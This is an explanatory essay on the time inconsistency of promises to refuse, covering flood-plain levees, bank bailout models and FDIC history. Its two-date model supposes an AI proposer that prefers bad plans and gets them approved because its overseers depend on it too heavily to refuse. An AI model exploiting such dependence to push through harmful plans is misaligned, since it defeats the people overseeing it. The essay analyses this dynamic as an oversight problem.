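# The time inconsistency of promises to refuse, from bank bailouts to AI plans

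## Why a promise to refuse can stop being believable

Economists and political scientists find time inconsistency in many kinds of public promise. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is announced but no longer best when it has to be carried out, even though the planner's goals have not changed. A promise to refuse something is a typical case. When the time comes, refusing may do more harm than giving in, and people who expect this have little reason to believe the promise.

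The standard illustration is a flood plain. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, supposed that society would be best off with no houses on the plain, but that if houses were there, it would make sense to spend money protecting them. The government would therefore like to announce that it will never build flood defences. If people believed this, nobody would live on the plain and no defences would be needed. But anyone thinking of building can work out that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them. So people build houses, and the US Army Corps of Engineers "subsequently builds the dams and levees". The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each step was reasonable given the one before.

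Real flood plains seem to behave roughly like this, though much of the evidence concerns existing defences, not promises about future ones. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimated that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house-building behind them by more than 50%. That shows how people respond to protection, but not how policymakers respond to people. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) comes closer to showing both. It fitted a model of where households choose to live to eight decades of census data, starting from the Flood Control Act of 1936, and then simulated two policymakers. One, who can bind herself to a long-term plan, builds levees and lets them gradually wear out because she knows that a promise of upkeep would draw more people in. The other, who decides afresh in each period, builds a substantially larger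 system, and the flow of people into the flood plain is three to four times as great. Because both policymakers are simulated, the comparison depends on how well the model captures how far ahead households look. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) used a similar model to study a proposed sea wall and found that it would create moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. In that model, developers and residents stay on the coast, and few move inland even over the long run.

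### How "rules versus discretion" changed its meaning

Economists had argued about whether policymakers should follow rules long before 1977, but on other grounds. According to Buol and Vaughan's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003), Henry Simons argued in the 1930s that rules for the money supply would make prices more predictable and so help people plan. Milton Friedman later added that policymakers have poor information and poor tools, so even well-meant attempts to steady the economy could unsettle it. An obvious weakness of these arguments is that they seem to give no reason to bind a policymaker who is clever, well informed and well-meaning.

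Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion gives a worse result even when everyone agrees on the objective and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. Discretion here means choosing the best action at each moment, given the situation at the time. They were explicit that the case against it does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Their main application was to inflation. A central bank that does what looks best each month ends up with high inflation and no extra employment, because firms and workers expect the inflation and set prices and wages accordingly.

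From then on the opposite of discretion was commitment, meaning an arrangement that makes changing a later choice impossible or not worth the penalty. A statement of intent, however solemn, is not a commitment in this sense. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, compared a commitment to a binding contract, which sets out in advance what someone will do and may make it depend on circumstances. Under discretion a person promises only to do whatever will best serve their aims at the time, and Barro remarked that such promises are easy to enforce. On this view discretion is a contract with no restrictive clauses. Nobody in business would think that the natural form of a contract, so the useful question is which clauses to write.

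A rule in this sense need not be rigid. In an example from Buol and Vaughan, a government could limit flood relief to 10 percent of a property's pre-flood value. It would still be acting after the flood, but in a way everybody knew beforehand. Even a law is not always enough to make a commitment. Barro points to the Gold Standard Act, which in 1933 turned out to be poor protection for Americans who held gold or had contracts payable in it. The promise has to be credible, meaning that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it.

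The word "consistent" can mislead, because Kydland and Prescott apply it to the worse policy. They call building the levees consistent because the government would make that choice again when the time came to decide. The policy of building nothing is better but inconsistent. Some popular accounts, including Buol and Vaughan's, call the rescue "inconsistent" instead.

### A model with two dates

In a small model of the mechanism, an oversight body (the people or institution with authority to approve or reject a plan drafted by an AI system) announces on the first date that it will reject bad plans. A proposer then submits either a good plan or a bad one, and on the second date the body approves or refuses it. A finance ministry that has promised no bailout is in much the same position when a bank is failing. A bailout is public support that spares a failing firm's creditors or owners losses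 they would otherwise bear. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* treats the no-bailout promise as one of three examples of time inconsistency, alongside monetary policy and the taxation of capital.

An approved good plan is worth +10 to society, an approved bad plan −20, and a refusal −100d. Here d stands for dependence, the degree to which ordinary activity would suffer disruption if the body refused the proposer's services or plans. It runs from 0, where hardly anyone would notice, to 1. The refusal cost, 100d, is what the refusing body, or those it serves, lose if it rejects the proposal. It depends on the fallback, which is what happens after a rejection (political scientists call this the reversion outcome). If another plan is ready, d is small. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers do not measure anything real.

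The proposer does best if the body approves a bad plan, less well if it approves a good one, and worst if it refuses. The proposer also knows all the numbers.

At the second date, the body approves a good plan, since +10 is better than any refusal. Approving a bad plan yields −20 and refusing it yields −100d, so refusing is better only if d is below 0.2.

At the first date, the proposer can foresee how the body would respond to a bad plan. If d is 0.1, refusing the bad plan would mean a loss of 10 and approving it a loss of 20, so the body would refuse. The proposer therefore submits the good plan, society gains 10, and the body never has to carry out its promise. If d is 0.5, refusing would mean a loss of 50, so the body would approve the bad plan and accept the loss of 20. The proposer therefore submits the bad plan and gets it approved. If it had believed the promise, it would have submitted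 the good plan and society would have gained 10 instead of losing 20, so its disbelief leaves society 30 worse off.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.5, body unable to approve a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a bad plan | −10 | −50 | −50 |
| Approving a bad plan | −20 | −20 | not possible |
| Response to a bad plan | refuse | approve | refuse |
| What the proposer submits | good plan | bad plan | good plan |
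| Result for society | +10 | −20 | +10 |

Even if the body sincerely means its promise on the first date, and the proposer knows this, the proposer still has to forecast what d, the level of dependence, will be on the second date. A body can truthfully announce that it will refuse bad plans when d is 0.1, then find that d has risen to 0.5 by the time a bad plan arrives. A proposer who foresaw this rise would have discounted the promise from the start.

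The outcome also changes abruptly. As d rises from 0.1 to 0.19, the result stays at +10: good plans come in, the body approves them, and its record stays clean. Just past 0.2, the result drops to −20. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that this kind of promise will hold if dependence grows further.

That cliff arises partly from the assumption that the proposer knows d exactly. With some uncertainty, the change would be smoother. Suppose the proposer gains 2 from an approved bad plan, 1 from an approved good plan and nothing from a refusal. It will then try the bad plan whenever it thinks the chance of refusal is below one half. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't require perfect foresight either; people only need some idea of how policy responds to circumstances.

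The model leaves out the usual remedies. It has only one round, so the body cannot build up a reputation, and there is no one to whom the body could delegate the decision. The model also assumes that the trigger, the finding or measured level that is supposed to set off the refusal, works perfectly, so the body always recognises a bad plan. Finally, it takes the refusal cost d as given, whereas on the flood plain the people the promise is meant to deter raise that cost with each house they build.

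### What the problem needs

Kydland and Prescott gave a more general version for two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policy in each period, x₁ and x₂ for what people do, and S for the welfare of society, which depends on all four. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second, so x₁ is a function X₁ of both policies. What they do in the second period is a function X₂ of both policies and of x₁. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled, and picks π₂ so that

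∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would count one more effect, and would set the sum of the expression above and the following term to zero:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The two governments choose the same policy only if the extra term is zero. The part before the bracket measures how expected policy influences earlier behaviour. The bracket measures how that behaviour affects society, both directly and through what people do later. By the second period, policy can no longer change the earlier behaviour, so a government with discretion leaves the term out.

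Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states the same two requirements in words. People must base present decisions on what they expect the government to do, and those decisions must have an external effect, meaning consequences for others that the decision-maker does not bear. Building a house on the flood plain meets both requirements, because the owner expects the levee and the public pays for most of it.

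Time inconsistency undermines a promise to refuse when three conditions hold, each of which an observer can look for. First, the promiser still has a choice when the proposal arrives. If it has none, it is committed and the problem disappears. Second, the refusal cost has by then risen above the harm of saying yes. If it has stayed low, as at d = 0.1, the promise is credible without any special arrangement. Third, other people act beforehand on the answer they expect. If nobody does, the promiser may still break its word one day, but that prospect does no damage in advance.

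The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the economics prize that the two men shared, stresses that the problem in their original result does not arise from conflicting aims between a government and its citizens. In the two-date model the aims do conflict, because the proposer prefers a plan that is bad for everyone else. This makes the outcome less surprising, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Stokey notes that aims in Kydland and Prescott's examples are only partly in harmony, since each household wants the same kind of thing but wants it for itself.

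### Weakness of will, new information and corruption

People break promises for many reasons, and most of them are not time inconsistency in the sense used here. The most similar is weakness of will. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans his spending over time and later departs from the plan, and traced this to the way people discount the future. Someone who discounts every future date at one constant rate keeps to his plan, because the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether he looks from 1956 or from 1957. He departs from the plan if he gives extra weight to whatever is near in time.

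Suppose, for instance, that someone counts today at full value and every later day at half. A chore that would take 6 units of effort tomorrow and bring 8 units of benefit the day after seems worth planning today, because the effort counts as −3 and the benefit as +4. Tomorrow the effort will count as −6 and the benefit still as +4, so they will put the chore off, even though nothing has changed except the day.

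Strotz's spender has a problem because of how he weighs time, whatever anyone else expects of him. The government in the flood example weighs time steadily, and Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that short-sightedness is not the cause. Its situation changed because other people acted on a forecast of what it would do. Both can respond in similar ways. Strotz's spender can precommit, for example by joining a savings club that pays poor interest or by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine. He can also do what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best one he will actually follow. An oversight body could do the same by assuming that it will approve whatever arrives once d has passed 0.2, and planning accordingly.

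Time inconsistency is different from changing a decision after learning something new. If the body promised to reject a plan and then discovered that the plan was good, approving it would be a sound change of mind. Time inconsistency can arise without any new information. In the two-period account from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, there is no uncertainty and everyone foresees everything, yet the government still departs from its announcement.

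A promiser who wants to give way will usually say that circumstances have changed, so it is hard to tell a real change from an excuse. One remedy is an escape clause, a written exception that lets the promiser depart from the promise under stated conditions. Barro saw merit in rules that allow for emergencies such as wars, but warned that outsiders may confuse a real contingency with cheating, and that policymakers will be inclined to blame an emergency for their own failure to follow the rule. He therefore wanted exceptions only for well-defined events.

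Bad approvals can also come from corruption or incompetence, which better officials can cure. In the two-date model, however, the officials are already honest, and the body's losses are society's losses. If every member were replaced with someone more scrupulous, the new body would still approve the bad plan at d = 0.5, because losing 20 is better than losing 50. Time inconsistency is not necessarily the most common cause of bad policy, and Stokey suspects that many of the biggest blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. A hard-to-change rule may help against those too, but for a different reason, and we can't tell from a bad approval alone which cause was at work.

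### Why it can help to be unable to give way

The body in the table's third column has fewer options than the one in the second, yet it does better. The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out why two decades before Kydland and Prescott. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book on game theory rather than the book itself.

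Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and so has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will not pay more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. By making one of his own choices worse, he has made his claim true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

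Schelling then distinguishes two kinds of threat. In the first, one only tells the other side what one would do anyway, such as match a competitor's price cut. In the second, one announces an act that one would not want to carry out when the moment came. In the two-date model, the same promise to reject bad plans is the first kind at d = 0.1 and the second kind at d = 0.5. At d = 0.5 the promise works only if the body can commit itself to refusing, and the more certain the refusal is, the less likely it is to be needed. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law and speaks of leaving the "last clear chance" to the other party, as when a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves it to the other driver to prevent a collision.

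A proposer can use the same device. Schelling cites what Arthur Smithies called coercive deficiency, in which an agency spends its yearly budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible. High dependence on a proposer's plans has this effect even if nobody intended it. Once daily life relies on those plans, the body that must approve or reject them has the last chance to avoid disruption, and the proposer doesn't need to threaten anything.

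Being unable to give way is a disadvantage if a bad plan arrives anyway. In the third column, refusing would lose the body 50, and it avoids that loss only because the proposer understands the situation and responds to it. Let q be the chance that a bad plan arrives through error or because the proposer did not know of the commitment. At d = 0.5 the bound body can then expect 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q, which is better than −20 as long as q is below one half. At d = 1 the limit is about 0.27. So as dependence rises, a smaller chance of such a mistake is enough to make binding itself the worse choice for the body. Strotz thought uncertainty also explained why individuals do not precommit more often, since people will pay to keep their options open.

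Commitments can also be cancelled. In the house example, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Schelling argues that this kind of contract moves the bargaining to the third party, and helps only if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. A legislature that binds itself by statute doesn't have to persuade a third party, because it can always repeal the statute itself.

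Refusals written into law do sometimes hold, including in a case almost identical to the one Kydland and Prescott described. In 1982 the US Congress passed the Coastal Barrier Resources Act, which bars new federal spending in designated stretches of coast, including disaster aid, infrastructure and federal flood insurance. Building there remains legal. *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared these areas with similar land outside the scheme. According to Carrier Management (2024), the study found that about forty years later the density of development was 83% lower inside the areas and 37% higher in neighbouring ones. Some of the building probably moved next door, but people appear to have believed the refusal. Congress has kept the law and expanded its coverage. A renewal in November 2024 added 294,000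 acres, bringing the total to 3.8 million, as Informed Infrastructure's *Thoughts From Engineers* reports.

Timing probably explains much of this. Congress chose land that was still largely empty, so refusing aid there hurt few people, and d in the model was close to zero when the promise began. According to Druckenmiller and colleagues, the mapmakers also counted only development visible on the ground, so a landowner or a county could not escape designation by producing plans to build. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether a legislature could make the same promise to a town that already exists. Even on empty land, the law withheld only federal money. At North Topsail Beach in North Carolina, the county zoned part of a designated area for dense building, two developers put in roads under a favourable agreement with the state, and the houses went up.

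## What economic models say about promises not to bail out banks

A government that promises not to rescue banks starts from a harder position than the US Congress did when it cut off federal money for undeveloped coastline, because households and firms already depend on the banks, while hardly anyone lived on that coastline. The harm from refusing a rescue also depends on how much the banks borrowed, what they lent on, and whether they all did the same thing. The two-date model took this refusal cost as given. Economists have also built models in which banks and their customers help determine it, and in which the government means well and understands the situation. Most of these models suggest that the government would like to bind itself, but at least one suggests that it might regret doing so.

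### Bankruptcy as a motive for managers

In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), Chari and Kehoe propose that private markets may be working efficiently and that government rescues themselves introduce the waste. This differs from the common view that governments rescue firms to correct a market failure. A 2009 version of the paper explains the mechanism in detail.

Lenders put money into firms, and each firm hires a manager, who decides how hard to work. Nobody else can observe his effort, but hard work makes a good result more likely. He is paid only if the result is good. If the result is bad enough, the contract also sends the firm into bankruptcy. The manager then loses his job and some of his reputation, and the firm's assets go to a less productive use. Bankruptcy only destroys value at that point, because the manager has already chosen his effort. Firms write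 it into the contract anyway because the manager has no money of his own to pay a fine, so bankruptcy is the only further penalty available.

The chance of a good result is p, the manager's pay after one is w, his loss in a bankruptcy is b, and the chance that a bad result leads to bankruptcy is h. He works harder until the cost to him of raising p a little further equals w + hb. If that cost is 10p, with w = 5, b = 4 and h = ½, then 10p = 7 and good results come 70% of the time. If the government steps in before every bankruptcy, h falls to zero and good results come only 50% of the time. The firm could make up for this with higher pay, but that would leave less for the lenders.

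The firm and the manager face a similar temptation, because once the work is done both would gain by abandoning the contract and carrying on. Chari and Kehoe assume that reputation restrains both firms and governments. If a firm renegotiates once, or a government rescues firms once, everyone will expect it to do so again. But the government has more to gain by giving way. Bankrupt firms sell their assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices and hurts healthy firms that own similar assets. A lender deciding whether to spare one firm ignores this effect, while a government that cares about everyone has to count it. The government may therefore rescue a firm even when the firm and its manager would have kept to their contract.

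The result depends on the threat of bankruptcy bringing benefits that outweigh the losses from bankruptcy. In the 2009 version, Chari and Kehoe show that this is true when assets lose little value in bankruptcy and managers respond strongly to incentives. The argument would be less convincing for a bank that fails in a general panic however well its managers worked. A rescue in which the managers are dismissed would presumably keep some of the penalty, though the rescues in Chari and Kehoe's model don't.

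### Why banks may gain by failing together

Walter Bagehot complained in 1873 that helping a bad bank discourages good ones, and for a long time economists studied the problem one bank at a time. People call a bank too big to fail if its failure would do so much damage that they expect the government to rescue it. In *Too many to fail* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that people can also expect a rescue when several banks fail at once, even if none of them is large.

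The players are the banks, a regulator and some outside investors. First, each bank chooses whether to lend to the same industry as the others. Then the loans do well or badly. Finally, the regulator decides whether to sell the failed banks or rescue them. If only a few have failed, the surviving banks can buy them. If many have failed, a rescue does less harm than a sale, because the survivors don't have enough cash and the assets may go to outsiders who are worse at managing them.

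*Too Correlated to Fail* (Minneapolis Fed, 2014) gives an example in which banks can make home loans only in Florida or New York. One of the two states will have a high default rate, but nobody knows which. To illustrate with invented amounts, suppose there are just two banks, and each earns 10 if its state does well and fails if its state does badly. A failed bank's loans are worth 8 to another bank and 5 to outsiders. Rescuing a bank costs society 2 and leaves the bank's owners with a stake worth 4.

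If the banks lend in different states, exactly one of them fails. The survivor can buy the failed bank's loans, worth 8, by matching the outsiders' price of 5, so it gains another 3, and the regulator has no reason to step in. If both lend in the same state, they both fail half the time. Selling them to outsiders would waste 3 on each bank, or 6 in all, while rescuing them costs 4. The regulator will therefore rescue them, whatever it announced beforehand.

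| | Different states | Same state, with rescue | Same state, without rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' gain if their state does well | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners' gain if their state does badly | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Owners' average gain | 6.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Average cost to society of handling failures | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Lending in the same state as the other bank is worth 7 to each bank, and lending in a different state is worth 6.5, so both lend in the same state. If the regulator could not bail them out, lending in the same state would be worth only 5, so they would choose different states and never fail together.

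The banks crowd together here because a rescued owner keeps 4, which is more than the 3 that a survivor gains by buying the other bank. A regulator could remove the incentive by leaving rescued owners with less than 3. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, find that this doesn't always work in a model with any number of banks, because owners with too small a stake may choose bad projects that benefit them personally. Acharya and Yorulmazer propose lending money to the surviving banks to buy the failed ones. Once the failures have happened, this does as well as a bailout, and it makes surviving more profitable, so banks have more reason to differ from one another. It can't help if no bank survives, as in the two-bank example.

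The argument holds only if surviving banks are short of cash and outsiders are noticeably worse at running a bank. If outsiders could get 6.5 from the failed loans instead of 5, a sale would waste only 1.5 per bank, which is less than the cost of a rescue. The regulator would then sell even if both banks failed, so its promise would be credible.

Some evidence supports the prediction about how governments behave. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When one bank failed, authorities usually found a private solution that didn't use taxpayers' money. In crises that affected the whole system, governments gave broad guarantees, hardly any banks went into liquidation, and creditors rarely lost money. But this doesn't show that banks chose similar loans in order to be rescued. They may also crowd into a market simply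 because it looks profitable.

*Too many to fail* finds that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to follow the herd. One plausible reason is that a large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone, while a small bank would be rescued only if others failed too. If so, a regulator who watches only the largest banks could miss much of the herding.

### How one bank's risk encourages the next

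*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models how much cash banks keep in reserve. The model includes banks, savers and a central bank. Banks first decide how much to lend and how much to keep back. A crisis may then hit all the banks at once, leaving them in need of new money to continue. The central bank then chooses how far to lower interest rates, and the surviving projects pay off at the end.

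Suppose a bank has 100 of its own money. Each unit of lending brings in a safe 0.2 and later a further 1.2, but outside investors can count on only 0.8 of that 1.2, because the bankers have to keep the rest as a reason to do their job. In a crisis, which has a chance of one in four, the 1.2 disappears unless the bank invests another full unit. With these illustrative values, Farhi and Tirole's formula for how much the bank can lend is

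100 / (0.2 + 0.25x),

where x is the reserve it keeps for each unit of lending. A careful bank sets x at 0.2, since even in a crisis it can borrow the other 0.8 at the normal rate. It lends 400 and has 80 in reserve. A bank that sets x at zero lends 500. In a crisis it loses everything unless the central bank makes borrowing so cheap that a promise of 0.8 later will raise a full unit now.

Bankers keep 0.4 on each unit that pays off. The careful bank therefore makes 160 on average. The bank with no reserve makes 200 if it can rely on cheap credit in a crisis and 150 if it can't.

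Cheap credit goes to everyone who borrows, including firms with projects that are not worth financing. The cost of funding those projects is much the same whether one bank needs help or all of them do. Suppose this fixed cost is 150 and there are ten banks. The central bank judges that keeping a bank with no reserve going is worth 120 to the people who depend on it, and the cheap loan costs savers 100, so the net gain is 20 per bank. If only one bank has no reserve, the central bank refuses to help, because it would be paying 150 to gain 20. If all ten have no reserve, it helps, because the gain is 200. It starts to help when eight banks have no reserve, because the gain is then 160, which is more than the fixed cost.

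If the other nine banks keep reserves, a bank earns 160 by doing the same and 150 by having none, so it keeps one too. If the other nine have no reserves, it earns 200 by copying them. Keeping a reserve would earn it only 180, the usual 160 plus a one-in-four chance of keeping 80 that it turned out not to need, so it has no reserve either. Once either pattern is established, no bank gains by being the only one to change.

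By the same calculation, made in advance, the careful pattern is better for society, at 96 per bank against about 91. A government that could commit itself would therefore promise no cheap credit. Pastén (2011), in *Time-Consistent Bailout Plans*, observes that in this setting a government that cannot commit keeps a no-bailout promise if people believe it and breaks it if they expect a bailout. So a change in expectations is enough to make the promise fail, even if the government's intentions and the state of the economy are unchanged. In the two-date model with d at 0.5, by contrast, the body would approve a bad plan whatever anyone believed.

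Farhi and Tirole's result depends on help being hard to target. Their main conclusions still hold when the central bank can pay banks directly, as long as it can't tell which banks are really in distress. The size of each bank hardly matters, because the central bank responds to the total amount at risk. Splitting the ten banks into twenty would help only if the failure of a large bank did more damage for each unit it had lent. Pastén makes a similar objection to Chari and Kehoe's proposal to limit the size of firms.

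Banks in this model also want to fail at the same time as their competitors. Finance textbooks advise the opposite, since a business that does well when others do badly can normally raise money more cheaply. *Collective Moral Hazard and the Interbank Market* (Altinoglu and Stiglitz, 2022) later reached the same result through a different mechanism, in which risky institutions hold claims on each other and so become too interconnected to fail.

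It is hard to tell how far this explains what banks did before the 2008 crisis. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 the short-term debt of investment vehicles set up by Citibank equaled 77% of the bank's equity, and for ABN Amro the figure was 201%. The vehicles had to renew this debt about once a month, and the banks had promised to support them. That looks like the pattern without reserves. But Farhi and Tirole note that the vehicles exploited loopholes in bank capital rules, which would have made them attractive even to a bank that expected no help.

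### A lenient response to a bank run

Depositors can also act on a rescue they expect. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they think others are about to, and if enough people do this, their fear proves correct. Economists usually study this with a model that Diamond and Dybvig published in 1983. The authorities could try to prevent runs by promising to freeze all deposits once the normal number of people have withdrawn, but Huberto Ennis and Todd Keister argued in 2009 that people may have good reason to doubt this promise.

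Suppose 100 people deposit $100 each. Half will need their money early and half can wait, but nobody else can tell which is which. Money left in the bank grows by 10%. The bank pays $104 to anyone who withdraws early. In normal times, only the 50 people who need their money early withdraw it, taking $5,200. The remaining $4,800 grows to $5,280, so each person who waited gets $105.60, more than they would have received by withdrawing early.

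If the authorities are certain to freeze deposits after 50 withdrawals, the people who wait will get $105.60 even if there is a run. Nobody who can wait has a reason to join a run, so none starts.

But suppose a run does start, and half of the first 50 people in the queue could have waited. When the authorities notice, 25 people who need their money now are still in the queue. If the authorities froze withdrawals, these people would get their money too late for it to help. A humane authority lets them withdraw, perhaps at a slightly lower $100 each. That takes $2,500 of the remaining $4,800, and the rest grows to $2,530, or $101.20 for each of the 25 people who waited. Those who waited would have done better to run and collect $104. Anyone who foresees this leniency and expects others to run will therefore run too.

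The leniency doesn't make a run inevitable. If everyone expects calm, no run occurs, and as Farhi and Tirole note, good and bad outcomes can both be possible. The argument also assumes that the authorities learn of the run late and can't tell which customers are in need. The problem would not arise if a bank could check each customer's reasons at the counter.

Keister (2010), in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility*, agrees that a strict freeze would prevent runs if the authorities could commit to it, but thinks that committing would be very difficult. His example is Argentina in 2001–02, where the authorities froze part of people's deposits, converted dollar accounts into pesos at a poor rate and replaced some deposits with long-term bonds. The case shows that governments improvise in a crisis, but not how many depositors had withdrawn their money because they foresaw this.

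### Bailouts as insurance

The published version of the same paper, *Bailouts and Financial Fragility* (Keister 2016), argues that banning bailouts may lower welfare and may even make a crisis more likely. To see why, suppose the government in the example of the 100 depositors adds $200 once it notices the run. The bank can then pay the 25 people in need their full $104, and those who wait get $105.60, just as they would in normal times. If people are sure of this, nobody who can wait has a reason to run, and the government never has to spend the $200. Like a promise to refuse, a promise to rescue can therefore prevent the situation in which it would have to be kept.

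Bailouts are less generous in Keister's model. The government first collects taxes, which it intends to spend on public services. Depositors then learn whether they need their money, and some may run. The government notices only after a certain number of withdrawals, and can then move some of the tax money to depositors who have not yet been paid. Because every dollar comes out of public services, it never covers the whole loss. But covering part of the loss is always worthwhile, and a planner who ran both the banks and the public budget would do so too. In this sense a bailout is insurance, because the whole public shares losses that would otherwise fall on a few.

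The insurance has the usual drawback. A bank that has paid out more to early withdrawers has less left when the crisis comes, and so receives a larger bailout. Let q be the chance of a crisis, and let m and M be the value of having one more dollar left in the bank in calm times and in a crisis. A planner would raise payments to early withdrawers until the value of a further dollar to them fell to

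(1 − q)m + qM.

A bank that expects a bailout stops only at (1 − q)m. It ignores what a spare dollar would be worth in a crisis because the government will make up the difference, so it pays out too much. Runs then become possible in cases where a planner would have avoided them.

A ban on bailouts restores the missing term but has two drawbacks. Banks have to insure themselves completely, so they become more cautious than the planner would want and pay too little to people who need money early. Depositors also lose more if they are still waiting when a run happens, so they have a stronger reason to withdraw before others do. Whether the ban makes runs more or less likely depends on whether the banks' extra caution outweighs the depositors' stronger incentive to run.

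The 2012 revision has a worked example in which savings grow by 5% and half of the depositors need their money early. If the chance of a crisis is below about 3%, the ban tends to make the system more fragile, because depositors' fear outweighs banks' caution. Above that, the ban tends to make the system less fragile. If the authorities notice a run only after half of the depositors have withdrawn, society is better off with the ban only when the chance of a crisis exceeds roughly 3.5%. Keister considers chances up to about 4.8%, because beyond that banks that expect a bailout would pay out so much that people would withdraw early even in calm times. These percentages depend on the values he chose, including a strong dislike of risk, and aren't estimates for any real banking system.

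The thresholds arise because the benefit of a ban depends on how likely crises are. If crises are very rare, the prospect of a bailout hardly changes how banks behave, so a ban has little to correct. But once a run has started, a waiting depositor loses just as much from the ban, however unlikely the run was.

Keister prefers to allow bailouts and tax banks' short-term debt. The tax is meant to make each bank account for the harm its early payments do to everyone else in a crisis, not to pay for the bailouts. At the right rate, the outcome matches the planner's. Keister and Narasiman found that this combination does better than restricting bailouts, whether or not self-fulfilling panics help cause runs.

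This defence has important limits. Keister assumes that the authorities bail out only as much as is efficient, without lobbying or favours. He accepts that some restrictions may be sensible where that isn't true, and that banks may respond to a tax by inventing new kinds of debt that the rules don't cover. He also argues only against a simple ban on bailouts. An authority that could commit to any plan, including a strict freeze on deposits, would always do better than one that decides as it goes along.

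### What decides between the two views

The models differ mainly in what a refusal would achieve. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that believe the promise keep reserves and get through a crisis without help, so refusing does no harm. In Chari and Kehoe's, some firms still go bankrupt, but the fear of bankruptcy makes managers work harder. In Keister's, depositors can panic even when their banks have been careful, and a ban on bailouts then withholds help from people who did nothing to cause the crisis. So a strict promise looks better when it would hurt the same people whose behaviour it is meant to change.

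The chance of a crisis also matters. In Keister's example, a higher chance of a crisis makes a ban more attractive, because banks that expect a rescue take more risk as a crisis becomes more likely, and a ban then prevents more bad behaviour. In the two-date model, however, a higher chance of a mistaken bad plan makes binding less attractive, because no commitment could deter those mistakes. To judge a real promise, one would need to know which kind of event is more common, and a government will rarely know this with much confidence.

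The case for promising not to bail out banks also depends on how much society relies on them. In the numerical version of Farhi and Tirole's model, the central bank valued each unit of continued lending at 0.24. If the value were below 0.20, it would never be tempted to step in. If it were above 0.25, giving money to banks would be worthwhile even in advance, and the case for promising not to would be much weaker. The model produces a promise that is both clearly worth making and hard to keep only between these values. The range is narrow partly because of the numbers chosen, but it seems right in general that high dependence makes a refusal harder to carry out and, beyond some level, may mean that refusing was never a good policy.

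The choice also depends on whether the government can restrain banks before a crisis. If it could require every bank in Farhi and Tirole's model to keep the careful bank's reserve, no bank would need cheap credit and the central bank would have no reason to offer it. Keister's tax has a similar effect while leaving bailouts available. If banks can easily get around such rules, a ban on bailouts becomes more attractive, but Keister's objection that it could make depositors more likely to run still applies. Chari and Kehoe consider it unrealistic to tell governments to refrain from bailouts, and they design their regulation on the assumption that a benevolent government will be tempted to give way.

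## Continental Illinois and the exceptions in American bank law

Chari and Kehoe expect even a well-meaning government to want to rescue failing firms. Since 1950, the US Congress has tried to limit bank rescues by law, but it has always left an exception for cases where refusing would do too much harm. The limits apply to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits up to a fixed amount and deals with failed banks.

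According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, the agency originally had two ways of handling a failing bank. It could close the bank and pay the insured depositors, or arrange for another bank to take it over. In 1950 Congress added a third, which let the FDIC put money into a bank that was still open if it found the bank "essential" to its community.

### The essentiality test

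The restriction was a late addition to the bill. According to *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985), a staff report of the House Committee on Banking, Finance and Urban Affairs, the Senate added it because the Federal Reserve was worried about free-wheeling aid. Congress did not define "essential" or "community". Hetzel suggests in *Too Big to Fail* that Congress was probably thinking of rural areas with only one bank.

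Normally the FDIC had to pay off the insured depositors unless it expected an alternative to cost less. Once it had found a bank essential, it could choose an alternative regardless of cost.

For twenty years the FDIC didn't use this power. Its *Open Bank Assistance Transactions* counts 82 failing banks between 1950 and 1970, none of which received support while still open. In 1971 Unity Bank in Boston got into trouble. It was small and badly run, but people regarded it as a black institution, and officials feared that its failure would set off riots. One of the FDIC's three directors objected that a first bailout would lead to many more. He was persuaded to abstain, and the other two approved the rescue. One of them, Irvine Sprague, thought at the time that the rescue could not set a precedent because it was "one of a kind". Shortly afterwards the FDIC rescued a large, mismanaged bank in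 Detroit for the same reason.

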